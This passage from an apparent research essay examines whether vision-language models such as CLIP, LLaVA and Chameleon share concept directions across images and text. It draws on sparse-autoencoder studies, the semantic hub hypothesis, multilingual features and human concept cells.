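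The paper also proves from its model's equations that a modality gap implies heterogeneity in at least one concept, but that concept may be modality itself. In the example with baseball and beaches, the third dimension would be a concept that is always present and has opposite directions in images and text, while baseball and beaches have no heterogeneity. The measured distances are better evidence that ordinary concepts have different directions, partly because the experiments' dictionaries had bias terms that could absorb a constant difference between images and text.

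Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training, which CLIP uses, may align the image and text directions for some concepts better than for others. In their model, a concept contributes to the average similarity of matching pairs in proportion to its mean squared strength. Training therefore does more to align common concepts, and rare ones may stay poorly aligned. If that is right, results for common concepts like "dog" or "red" could overstate how well the directions match for a rare one, such as a particular bridge.

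### A latent that responds to both directions

One matched pair of latents in CLIP responds to baseball. Their activations have a correlation of 0.67, and the cosine distance between their directions is 0.42. Lee and colleagues also give a pair for police officers, with a distance of 0.50.

Suppose a dictionary trained only on text has a baseball latent whose encoder vector is the text direction ψ, and an invented bias of −0.3. If baseball is present at strength 1 and nothing else is, the latent's activations are

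on the caption: 1 − 0.3 = 0.70

on the photograph: 0.58 − 0.3 = 0.28

The latent is active on both the caption and the photograph, although their directions are about 55 degrees apart. With a bias of −0.6, it would still be active on the caption, at 0.40, but not on the photograph. Whether this latent counts as cross-modal therefore depends on its threshold as well as on the model.

A dictionary trained on both modalities can also have a latent for the image direction φ. With a bias of −0.3, that latent reaches 0.70 on the photograph, and the text latent again reaches 0.28. If the dictionary keeps only the strongest latent, the photograph activates the image latent and the caption activates the text latent. The same two directions therefore look like one shared latent in the text dictionary and like separate image and text latents in the joint dictionary. A text dictionary cannot show this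 split because it has no latents trained on images.

The difference in direction also affects interventions. The text direction accounts for 0.58², or about 34%, of the squared length of the photograph's baseball component. If a language model had two such directions, completely removing the text direction from an image token would leave the other 66%. The model might still recognise baseball from that, so an unchanged answer would not show that it had no direction for baseball in images.

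### The cost of a merged latent

Some researchers train joint dictionaries differently so that a concept uses the same latent in both modalities. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that image and text encoders each partly recover the process behind both kinds of data. Their Iso-Energy assumption is that a multimodal concept has the same average squared activation in images and text, while a concept specific to one modality need not. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the embeddings. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues argue that a small penalty based on their assumption helps to select one that recovers the shared concepts and is useful for studying the geometry of the embeddings.

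The assumption can fail for a concept that images and text share. For example, the sky is visible in most outdoor photographs, but few captions mention it. A sky latent with equal average activation in both modalities would misrepresent one of them.

Lee and colleagues analyse a version of the Iso-Energy loss that rewards latents for being active on both an image and its caption:

image error + text error − λ × (image activation × text activation, summed over latents)

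Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two directions of a single concept. Separate latents have no error, but they also earn no reward, because no latent is active on both. The best merged latent points halfway between the two directions. It has an error of (1 − ρ)/2 in each modality and earns a reward of λ(1 + ρ)/2, with all of these quantities multiplied by the mean squared activation. Merging lowers the loss when

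λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For the baseball pair, the threshold weight is 0.84/1.58, or about 0.53. Above it, the two latents merge, and the error rises from zero to 0.21 times the mean squared activation in each modality. The merged latent makes the codes easier to compare, but its direction is about 27 degrees from each direction the model uses.

The group-sparse loss from Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, penalises each latent according to its combined activity. If aⱼ is latent j's activation on the image and bⱼ its activation on the caption, the penalty is

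λ Σⱼ √(aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

The penalty is 2λ for two latents that are each active at strength 1 in a different modality, but only about 1.41λ for one latent active at strength 1 in both. It therefore encourages both shared latents and sparse codes. If baseball always appeared at strength 1, the baseball latents would merge at penalty weights between about 0.57 and 1.26, according to Lee and colleagues' formulas. At higher weights, the total loss would be lower if the dictionary left baseball out.

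These calculations consider one concept in isolation, so they don't predict how many concepts a real dictionary will merge. But they show that a shared latent learned with such a loss is poor evidence of a shared direction, because the loss can merge two directions that are far apart if its weight is large enough.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Lee and colleagues propose keeping separate directions for images and text and linking the latents afterwards. They train one dictionary on images and another on text, then choose the one-to-one matching of latents with the highest total correlation over image-caption pairs. The matching renumbers the text latents and leaves their directions unchanged.

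They compared this with the other methods on CLIP, training on about 2.8 million image-caption pairs and giving every method the same number of parameters. For retrieval, they ranked COCO captions by how similar their latent activations were to those of an image, and ranked images for each caption the same way. Recall@1 is the percentage of cases in which a correct match ranked first. They also measured how often the latents identified the correct ImageNet category.

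| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6% |
| Separate dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
| Separate dictionaries, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1% |

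Matching scored 16.0 on image-to-text, more than double the next best method's 7.1, with no loss in reconstruction. The unmatched dictionaries scored zero because latent 12 in one has no connection with latent 12 in the other. The group-sparse loss was slightly better on ImageNet but had the highest reconstruction error.

The advantage of matching depends on the settings. When the dictionaries could use 64 latents per input instead of 32, the group-sparse loss had a slightly higher image-to-text Recall@1 than matching (11.8 against 11.2). With a larger OpenCLIP model, matching scored 27.4, the Iso-Energy loss 27.1 and the plain shared dictionary 26.5, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the same model, the shared dictionary was clearly better than matching on ImageNet (50.9% against 42.4%). So shared latents can work well even where the directions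 differ somewhat.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues chose a text latent for each of COCO's 80 object categories by comparing captions that mention the object with captions that do not. They then added the direction of the matching image latent to the embeddings of 100 images without the object, and searched the collection for the most similar images. Their method retrieved images containing the object better than the alternatives did. Researchers can thus use a text latent to find a useful image direction even if the two latents have different directions.

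Neither result requires images and text to share a direction for the same concept. The retrieval score shows that many image latents and text latents are reliably active together. The matching learned these pairs from millions of captioned images, and it may also link things that merely occur together, such as a baseball bat in pictures and the word "pitcher" in captions. Because the matching is one-to-one, it cannot represent the many-to-many bridges that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

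### Shared latents by design

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) requires different models to use the same latents but lets each keep its own directions. Its main experiments take inputs from DINO (an image model), CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. Each model has its own encoder and decoder in the dictionary. For each image and its caption, SPARC adds each latent's scores across the three models and selects the k latents with the highest totals. All three models must use these k latents, but their activation values can differ. A second loss term trains the dictionary to reconstruct the other models' embeddings from one model's latent values.

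Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues argue that this gives people one set of concepts to inspect instead of a separate set for each model. It also lets people use a text description to locate an object in the features of an image model that learned without text. On their measure of concept alignment, which uses Jaccard similarity (the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union), SPARC scored 0.80 and an earlier method, Universal Sparse Autoencoders, scored 0.22. In SPARC, 84.4% of the 8,192 latents were active for all three models and the rest were active for none. When each model selected its own latents, 48.8% were active for only two of the three, even with the second loss term.

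SPARC has no partly shared latents because it selects latents by their total score across an image and its caption. Suppose a latent scores 5 on the image and 0.1 on the caption. The high total can get it selected for both, so it will be active on the caption even though the caption alone would hardly have activated it. To test whether text activates the latent, researchers would need to process the text without its image. SPARC's decoder directions for DINO and CLIP lie in separate spaces, so a shared latent does not mean a shared direction.

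Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, try to make shared latents more meaningful by improving how they respond to images. In ordinary dictionaries, a latent for a park bench may also be active on the grass around it. Liao and colleagues group nearby image patches that are linked by the model's attention. One penalty discourages a latent from being active in several groups, and another encourages the patches in a group to use the same few latents. They argue that keeping a latent from responding to background patches should also make it easier to match with one meaning in text.

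They tested this on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, with dictionaries trained on both image and text tokens. Language models summarised what each latent responded to in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries were consistent. A latent counted as multimodal if it had both summaries.

| Layer | Multimodal, ordinary | Multimodal, structured | Consistent among multimodal, ordinary | Consistent among multimodal, structured |
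|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 40.4% | 32.2% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

In the structured dictionaries, a larger share of the multimodal latents were consistent, but there were fewer multimodal latents in total. Multiplying the percentage of latents that were multimodal by the percentage of those that were consistent gives the share of all summarised latents that were both. This share rose slightly at layer 5, from 23% to 24%, but fell from 25% to 18% at layer 10, from 22% to 14% at layer 15 and from 20% to 18% at layer 20. The penalties may have removed false links between images and text, or turned some genuinely shared latents into image latents.

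In the ordinary dictionaries, about 70% of the latents that responded to both modalities did not have consistent meanings. The structured dictionary has such latents too. One responds to pug dogs in images and the word "umpire" in text, and another to city skylines in images and Pomeranian dogs in text. Activity in both modalities is therefore not enough to show that a latent represents the same concept in both.

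### Dictionary size and random seed

Whether a concept has one latent or two can also depend on the size of the dictionary. If there are fewer latents than image and text directions, some directions have to share a latent. In Lee and colleagues' model, when two concepts are equally strong, sharing a latent adds an error proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the similarity between their directions. The dictionary therefore merges the most similar directions first, regardless of what they mean. For example, if the image directions for wolves and huskies had a similarity of 0.80, and the image and text directions for wolves had a similarity of 0.58, then 1 − ρ would be 0.20 for the first pair and 0.42 for the second. A small dictionary would merge the image directions for the two animals before it merged the image and text directions for wolves.

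A larger dictionary can give each of these directions its own latent, so it may separate wolves from huskies but also use different latents for wolves in images and wolves in text. A concept can therefore have one shared latent in a small dictionary and two in a large one, even though the model is the same. The total number of latents can overstate a dictionary's usable size, because some latents are never active.

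The random seed used to train a dictionary matters mostly for rare concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of each pair of dictionaries as well as possible and averaged the similarity of the matched directions. The average similarity was 0.16 for all latents but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Common latents, such as those for "red" or "two women", appeared repeatedly. Latents for yaks or Valentine's Day hearts had coherent meanings but might not appear in the next run.

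A latent for a particular landmark is likely to be unstable. If it responds to both text and images in one dictionary, retraining the dictionary with different seeds would show whether that result depends on the seed. Even if the latent is missing from another dictionary, the model may still represent the landmark in the same way.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the dictionaries' training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. Dictionaries trained mostly on images had more image latents, and those trained mostly on text had more text latents, but the most active latents stayed similar. So the number of latents for each modality is a poor measure of how much of a model's space belongs to images or text.

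### From embeddings to language models

Most of the evidence for different directions comes from contrastive embedding spaces, and it may not apply to the residual stream of a language model. Lee and colleagues studied only contrastive models and left systems such as LLaVA to future work. Papadimitriou and colleagues studied only one autoregressive model, AIMv2, which learned by predicting data piece by piece.

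Image and text directions could match either more or less closely in a language model with an adapter than in CLIP. CLIP's training directly compares image embeddings with text embeddings, while the usual training of a language model with an adapter only rewards producing the right words, so it puts less pressure on image tokens to match the text directions. But the same layers process both kinds of token, and they may use an image token more easily if it resembles the activations text produces. Text dictionaries reconstruct image tokens well in Gemma's later layers, which suggests that the directions overlap substantially, although it doesn't show that any particular concept has the same direction for images and text.

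Estimates of how many latents images and text share in language models depend on the definition of "shared". By Liao and colleagues' standard, a latent that is active mostly on images can count as multimodal if its rarer text activations have a clear summary, whereas the modality score would classify it as an image latent. This could explain much of the difference between Liao and colleagues' high multimodal rates and the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

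Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used a stricter definition for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 of the dictionary's 131,072 latents and had a larger model propose one label from the images that most activated each latent and another from the texts. They called a latent multimodal if both CLIP and another model, ALIGN, gave the two labels a similarity above 0.8. They found 132 multimodal, 470 visual and 2,291 textual latents.

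Only 249 latents had both labels. Of these, 223 passed at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9, so the count depends heavily on the cut-off, which Lanza and colleagues chose as a compromise. The two labels may also match too easily, because a label for one modality could include information from the other. The labelling model received the related question and answer when it labelled images, and the related images when it labelled text. This extra context was meant to improve the labels, and their visual labels did fit the images much better than those of an earlier method.

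Neither of these studies can show whether images and text use the same direction in a language model, because each latent in their dictionaries has only one decoder direction for both modalities. If the model used two directions as similar as those for baseball in CLIP, a single latent could still respond to both.

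## Arguing from a shared response to a shared concept

Even if a photograph of a bridge and a sentence about one moved a model's vectors in exactly the same direction, it would take a further argument to show that the model has one concept of a bridge. With X standing for the thing in question, the argument usually goes like this:

1. A latent tracks X in text.
2. The same latent tracks X in images.
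3. Nothing else that these texts and images have in common explains both responses.
4. The model uses the latent's direction for X in text and for X in images.
5. Therefore, the model has one concept of X.

### What supports each premise

| Premise | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The latent tracks X in text | Label tests on texts that activate the latent and texts that don't; activation on texts about X that researchers collected without looking at the latent |
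| It tracks X in images | Rates of misses and false alarms on labelled photographs; more weakly, matching rates |
| No confound explains both | Pictures without writing; pairs of similar scenes with and without X; shuffled labels |
| The model uses it in both | Removal and replacement in text and at image tokens, compared with random directions |

A sceptic could object that texts contain only words about bridges, so the latent tracks mentions of bridges rather than bridges themselves. It will probably be active on "There is no bridge here" as well as on "There is a bridge here". We should expect this from a concept, because a person also has to think of bridges to understand the first sentence. But the objection does show that "tracks" means different things in the two modalities. In text, the latent tracks whether bridges are being discussed, and in images, whether one is visible.

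Any set of photographs fits many descriptions. Pictures of bridges, for example, are also pictures of long structures above open space. Better controls rule out some descriptions but never leave only one. A researcher can still check whether the latent has the same boundaries in text and images. Suppose it is active on texts about aqueducts and jetties but not on texts about tunnels. If it follows the same pattern on pictures, a shared category is a good explanation, because two categories learned separately would be unlikely to have the same odd boundaries.

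No list of confounds is complete, but researchers can test any other confound a critic names. However, no control on the pictures can rule out the possibility that images and text have separate directions that overlap, like the two baseball directions in CLIP. Ruling this out requires estimating each direction.

One objection to the premise about use is that information can be present without affecting the answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested three vision-language models on finding which point in one picture corresponds in meaning to a point in another. In all three, the image tokens carried more information about the match than the answer position did. Qwen-8B answered 43.8% of these questions correctly, and a probe at the answer position did no better (43.3%). Interventions that work in both modalities meet this objection, but they leave open whether an edit that changes the answer reproduces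 something the model normally does.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a view of what it takes to have a concept.

### What having a concept could require

The weakest requirement for having a concept is sorting. By this standard, a system has the concept of a bridge if it responds differently to bridges than to other things. A vending machine sorts coins, but few people would say that it has a concept of money. The premises about tracking and confounds establish only sorting.

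A stronger requirement is that the sorting guides behaviour. A model meets it if it calls the pictured structure a bridge, counts bridges when asked, and stops doing so when a researcher removes the relevant direction. The premise about use usually supports this for only one kind of behaviour, because most experiments only check which noun the model writes.

The strongest requirement is inference. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can conclude from a photograph that people can cross the river there and that a tall ship may not be able to pass. If a model uses a single concept for text and images, what it learned about bridges from text should also apply to a bridge in a picture. A researcher could tell the model that every bridge in a town closes at noon, show it a photograph of one of those bridges taken at one o'clock, and ask whether a cyclist can cross. The right answer would show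 that the model had connected the picture with a rule it had only read, but not how it did so, because it could first turn the picture into the word "bridge" and then reason from the word.

Calling something a representation claims less than calling it a concept. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that representations partly drive what language models do, but stays neutral on whether those representations are concepts.

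### Harding's criteria and one bridge latent

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the part to misrepresent the property.

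Information here means mutual information. If Z is the property and h the activations,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Harding measures it with a probe trained to predict Z from h. A probe with a low enough error guarantees that the mutual information is above some minimum.

In an earlier example, 100 of 10,000 photographs showed a bridge, and a latent was active on 90 of those and 198 of the others. Because bridges are rare, the initial uncertainty about whether a photograph shows one is only 0.081 bits. Knowing whether the latent is active lowers the uncertainty to 0.037 bits, a reduction of about 0.044 bits, or 54%. The latent meets the criterion for these photographs, although most of the ones that activate it show no bridge.

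To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher edits the activation so that it carries less information about bridges and sees whether the output gets worse. Harding sets two conditions on the edit. Every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers must become less certain about bridges, and the predictions of probes for other properties must not change. Her example is the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where the language model BERT has to give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An edit meant to remove information about which nouns are plural might also damage the model's analysis of the sentence structure. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the error to the loss of information about plurals.

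Setting a single latent to zero can fail both conditions. If the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is set to zero, a latent for San Francisco scenery may still carry information about the bridge, so a new probe could detect the bridge in the edited vector. The edit may also remove information about the colour red. Training probes for bridges, colours and locations on the edited vectors would reveal either problem.

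To test for misrepresentation, a researcher can start with a photograph of a pier that strongly activates the bridge latent and that the model labels "bridge". The researcher lowers the latent to its usual value for piers and leaves other information unchanged. If the model then outputs "pier", the latent had misrepresented the pier as a bridge. If the model already output "pier" before the change, the latent is probably mislabeled and stands for something like walkways above water. This test could have helped interpret the drawing of a dog whose collar activated a latent for mouths.

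*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adopts criteria similar to Harding's for information and use but calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes. That criterion seems worth keeping for a claim about concepts, because it separates the model's mistakes from the labeller's.

Yetman's own account gives four conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He objects to tying representation to success. For example, someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round fails to reach their destination because they are using the map. This also counts against judging whether a model uses a latent only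 by whether removing it makes the output worse. If a developer had trained a model never to name the Golden Gate Bridge, removing the bridge latent might not lower the model's accuracy. It is safer to predict how the output should change and check for that change.

Harding defines information and use relative to a task. If a bridge latent passed every test on questions about text and again on questions about photographs, the results would therefore establish two claims about representation, one for each task. To connect these claims, a researcher could choose the probes on text and use them unchanged to design the edits on images. If these edits had the predicted effects, the model would be decoding the two kinds of input in at least a similar way.

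### Four explanations of a shared response

| Explanation | What the latent does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that belongs to no modality | Stands for X, however X is presented | The latent supports answers that don't contain the word for X, and similar latents can exist for things without names |
| A language-centred hub | Belongs to a space organised by the model's main language, into which the model translates images | In the middle layers, image tokens come close to words of that language, and properties without names are poorly represented |
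| Preparation for output | Makes the model more likely to write the word for X | The latent is most active just before that word and responds to everything the word can name |
| A learned association | Links two representations, so that one activates the other | The link depends on which pairs the model or adapter trained on, and a researcher can disrupt one representation while leaving the other intact |

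More than one explanation can hold in the same model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a request for the opposite of "small". They found features for smallness and for opposites, and separate "say large" features that promote the answer. The "say smile" latent that turned a drawn smile into a frown appears to be the same kind of feature as "say large".

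Association may also explain how a model acquired a concept, which is compatible with the model having that concept. People learn that a face and a name belong to the same person by encountering them together. The two explanations conflict only if the model has nothing more than the association, so that it can get from the picture to the word but can't apply what it knows about one to the other.

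### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in the middle layers, even if one input is an image and the other a sentence. They took the idea from a theory in neuroscience on which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines information from regions for sight, hearing and other senses. The hypothesis makes two claims. The first concerns a shared space:

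similarity(image, its caption) > similarity(image, another caption)

The second is that words of the model's dominant language anchor this space. For instance, when an English-dominant model reads Chinese, the representations in its middle layers should be closer to the English word for what comes next than to the Chinese one.

The tests on languages supported both claims. The models represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3 read 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, also represented translations similarly but had no clear dominant language in its middle layers.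 Its result therefore supports the first claim but not the second, because it shows that a shared space doesn't need a dominant language.

The evidence for images is weaker. In LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, 1,000 COCO images were more similar to their own captions than to random ones, but this is as easy a test as comparison with randomly shuffled labels. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue and black images, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the right colour for just over 20% of image tokens at the best layer. That is far above chance but still a minority. In other models, fewer image tokens could be recognised with the logit lens than by comparing them with words in context, so the choice of tool may account for part of the low figure.

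Wu and colleagues then edited Chameleon's image tokens. They showed it images with two colours and replaced the vectors at the patches of one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained, and counted a success only if it named the new colour and the one they had left alone. The success rate exceeded 80% at the best layers, over 48 combinations. If the edit had only made the model more likely to write the new colour word, it should have interfered with the other colour as well.

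This control makes simple word bias unlikely, but the edit still put a word's vector where an image token had been. Wu and colleagues consider the objection that this resembles giving the model a half-language, half-image input. They reply that Chameleon was never trained on half-images, and that the edit repeats the word's vector at every patch and holds it constant through the later layers. These differences make the model's success more surprising, but they don't show that a green patch normally produces the vector for "green".

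An experiment with the audio model SALMONN comes closer to showing inference. The model was given a recording of an animal and asked whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the vector for a non-mammal's name minus the vector for the original animal's name made "no" more likely, and the reverse edit made "yes" more likely. Since the answer doesn't contain the animal's name, the later layers must have used the added direction to do something other than repeat a word.

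Later studies complicate the idea that images are translated into language. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), image tokens placed in the input sequence gradually merged with text tokens over the layers. When the model instead received visual information separately at each layer, the image and text representations stayed apart at every depth. So not every vision-language model needs a hub, although the comparison projected the representations onto only three dimensions, which can hide both overlap and separation. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens enter the language model already organised by meaning, with visually related patches close together, while text tokens acquire meaning gradually. If so, language does not create the organisation of the image tokens, though it may still affect which parts of it the later layers use.

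### Features shared between languages

The same argument is more developed in research on languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 were among the influential features for all three, so a feature can be active in all three languages but influential in only some of them.

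They next replaced parts of the computation with features they had found in English prompts. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced an opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer. The first edit worked only at about four times the features' natural activation, so it doesn't show that the features have this effect at normal strength.

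The change from "small" to "hot" is especially informative because the model did not answer "hot". It applied the operation to the new input, so the replaced features did more than prepare a word. Researchers could run the same test with pictures by replacing the cat latents with dog latents on a photograph of a cat, then asking the model what people call the young of this animal. An answer of "dog" rather than "puppy" would suggest that the latents were only preparing a word for output.

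To test how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. English was still privileged, because the multilingual "say large" features often promoted English words more directly than words in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe the features as multilingual, with English as the default output. On this view, Wu and colleagues' logit lens may have found English words partly because it measures how a vector would affect the output.

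*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the share of English in the training data. Shared representations appeared even without English or any other dominant language, which counts against the idea that a dominant language creates the hub. But Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, start from the observation that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts, yet fail the same question in another language. So a model may share features across languages for the people and places in a question and still fail to draw the same inferences about them in each language. The gap between questions about named and pictured landmarks could be a similar failure.

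A shared concept is harder to establish between text and images than between languages. A multilingual model trains on all its languages with the same objective, and those languages often borrow words from each other and describe the same events. A frozen text-only model has itself learned nothing from pictures, and receives them through a separately trained image encoder and adapter. Shared features between French and Chinese make a shared concept for text and images more plausible, but they are not evidence for it.

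### Cases that separate the explanations

Most experiments use cats, bridges and colours, for which all four explanations predict nearly the same result. Less convenient examples would distinguish them better.

**One word for two things.** A photograph of the bird and one of the building machine can both lead a model to write "crane". These are the results to expect from three kinds of latent:

| Latent | Photo of the bird | Photo of the machine | "The crane waded" | "The crane lifted a beam" |
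|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Machine | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |
| The word "crane" | Active | Active | Active | Active |

The test needs photographs of both the bird and the machine, since a latent for the word "crane" looks exactly like a latent for the bird if the researcher only uses birds. Asking for the answer in Spanish would also help, because Spanish has different words for the bird (*grulla*) and the machine (*grúa*). A latent that prepares the model to say the English word should then become less active, but a latent for the bird should not. Nobody seems to have published this test for text-learned latents on image tokens. The nearest finding is the latent in Gemma-3-4B that grouped pictures of sea otters, sea urchins and sea slugs, apparently because their names all contain "sea".

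The sentence "There is no bridge here" is about bridges, but a photograph of a river without a bridge usually isn't. A latent for the topic of bridges should be active on the sentence and inactive on the photograph. To represent the sentence's meaning, the model also needs something that marks the bridge as absent. A photograph of a road that ends at one bank and continues from the other would match the sentence better, because it gives the viewer a reason to think of a missing bridge. If the bridge latent were active on this picture, a researcher who counted only visible bridges would record a false alarm. Benchmarks such as POPE test models on absent objects, but they score the answers without examining the latents.

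A red cube on a blue ball and a blue cube on a red ball can activate the same four latents, for red, blue, cube and ball. A list of the latents active anywhere in the picture would then be the same for both scenes, and a judge who checked the labels against the picture would miss the difference. To represent that difference, the model needs to bind each colour to its shape. In an image it might do this by position, with "red" and "cube" active at the same tokens. In a sentence, attention might carry "red" to the token for "cube". Even if images and sentences share a latent for "red", the model may represent "red cube" differently in each.

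Wu and colleagues tested binding in text by comparing sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions of who did what. The mismatched descriptions exchanged the two names, so both versions contained the same words. Most of the models still represented the sentence as more similar to the correct description, but BLOOM did little better than chance. For images, they asked Chameleon-7B about the spatial relationship between two colours, but it couldn't answer even without an edit. Their successful experiment shows that the model can lose one colour and keep the other, but not that it represents which colour is where. An equivalent test for images would compare a picture of the cube and ball with the correct sentence and with one that exchanges the colours.

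Sunlight makes a net of bright, moving lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Physicists call these lines caustics, but few captions use the word. If the model translates images into words, it may reduce the pattern to "water" and "light" and lose what distinguishes it from other patterns described the same way. If the model's concepts aren't tied to text or images, it could have a direction for the pattern without having a word for it.

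A dictionary trained on text probably lacks a latent for something people seldom write about, so it is poorly suited to this case. Researchers would have to find the direction in images and then check whether a description, such as "a net of bright lines on the bottom of a pool", also activates it. The neighbouring patches in *Process then Retrieve* suggest that unnamed visual similarities are still present at the input to the language model. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether these similarities persist through the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues locate the hub.

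### Concept cells in people

Discussions of cross-modal features often refer to neurons that Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, after recording from electrodes in the medial temporal lobes of epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to each of seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron from later recordings that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells.

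The invariance has exceptions. The Winfrey neuron also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston neuron was inactive when she was pictured beside Brad Pitt but active for her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. These neurons might stand for broader categories, or for one thing and its associates. Experimenters can't test many alternatives with about a hundred pictures per session. Someone testing a bridge latent with a few hundred images has much the same problem, but can always run more.

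Neurons that respond to both a picture and its written name are also less common than the famous examples suggest. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 314 neurons or small groups of neurons that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. Yet people connect a face with its name. If the human brain combines single-modality and cross-modal neurons, finding that a model's latents are split by modality is weak evidence that the model lacks a shared concept.

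Concept cells can also be active when the thing they represent isn't there. In the recordings by Niediek and colleagues, concept cells in the amygdala and hippocampus became more active while patients recalled an item from a story, before its picture appeared. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found that 33 of 61 concept neurons responded to a picture of something else only when the task required comparing it with the neuron's own concept. We would expect these responses from cells that support thinking about things, but not from cells that only detect visible ones. A researcher could run the same experiment on a model by showing it a photograph of a tunnel, asking how the structure differs from a bridge, and checking whether the bridge feature is active, excluding tokens where the word "bridge"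 itself explains the activity.

Neuroscientists disagree about what a single invariant neuron shows. In the 1960s, Lettvin proposed "grandmother cells", each responding to one familiar person. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea by Barwich, argues that concept cells are grandmother cells. It claims that, by definition, nobody can assign a meaning to a single neuron in a population code, so a neuron with a clear meaning can't be part of such a code. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes each concept as an assembly of neurons. A picture and a name activate different parts of the assembly, and these parts activate the rest.

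The argument from definition seems too quick, because several neurons can each respond to the same person and still work only as a group, just as several latents can cover one topic. On the assembly account, association is also part of how a concept works, so a picture and a name may start with different activity and still lead to one concept. A researcher who compares only the first layers at which a model responds could therefore miss what the picture and the name later have in common.

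Another reason for caution about the comparison is that concept cells may support memory of particular events more than general knowledge. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe these cells as building blocks of episodic memory and contrast them with the more distributed representations in the neocortex that support general knowledge. A concept cell for Aniston may therefore help someone remember meeting her more than it helps them know what an actress is.

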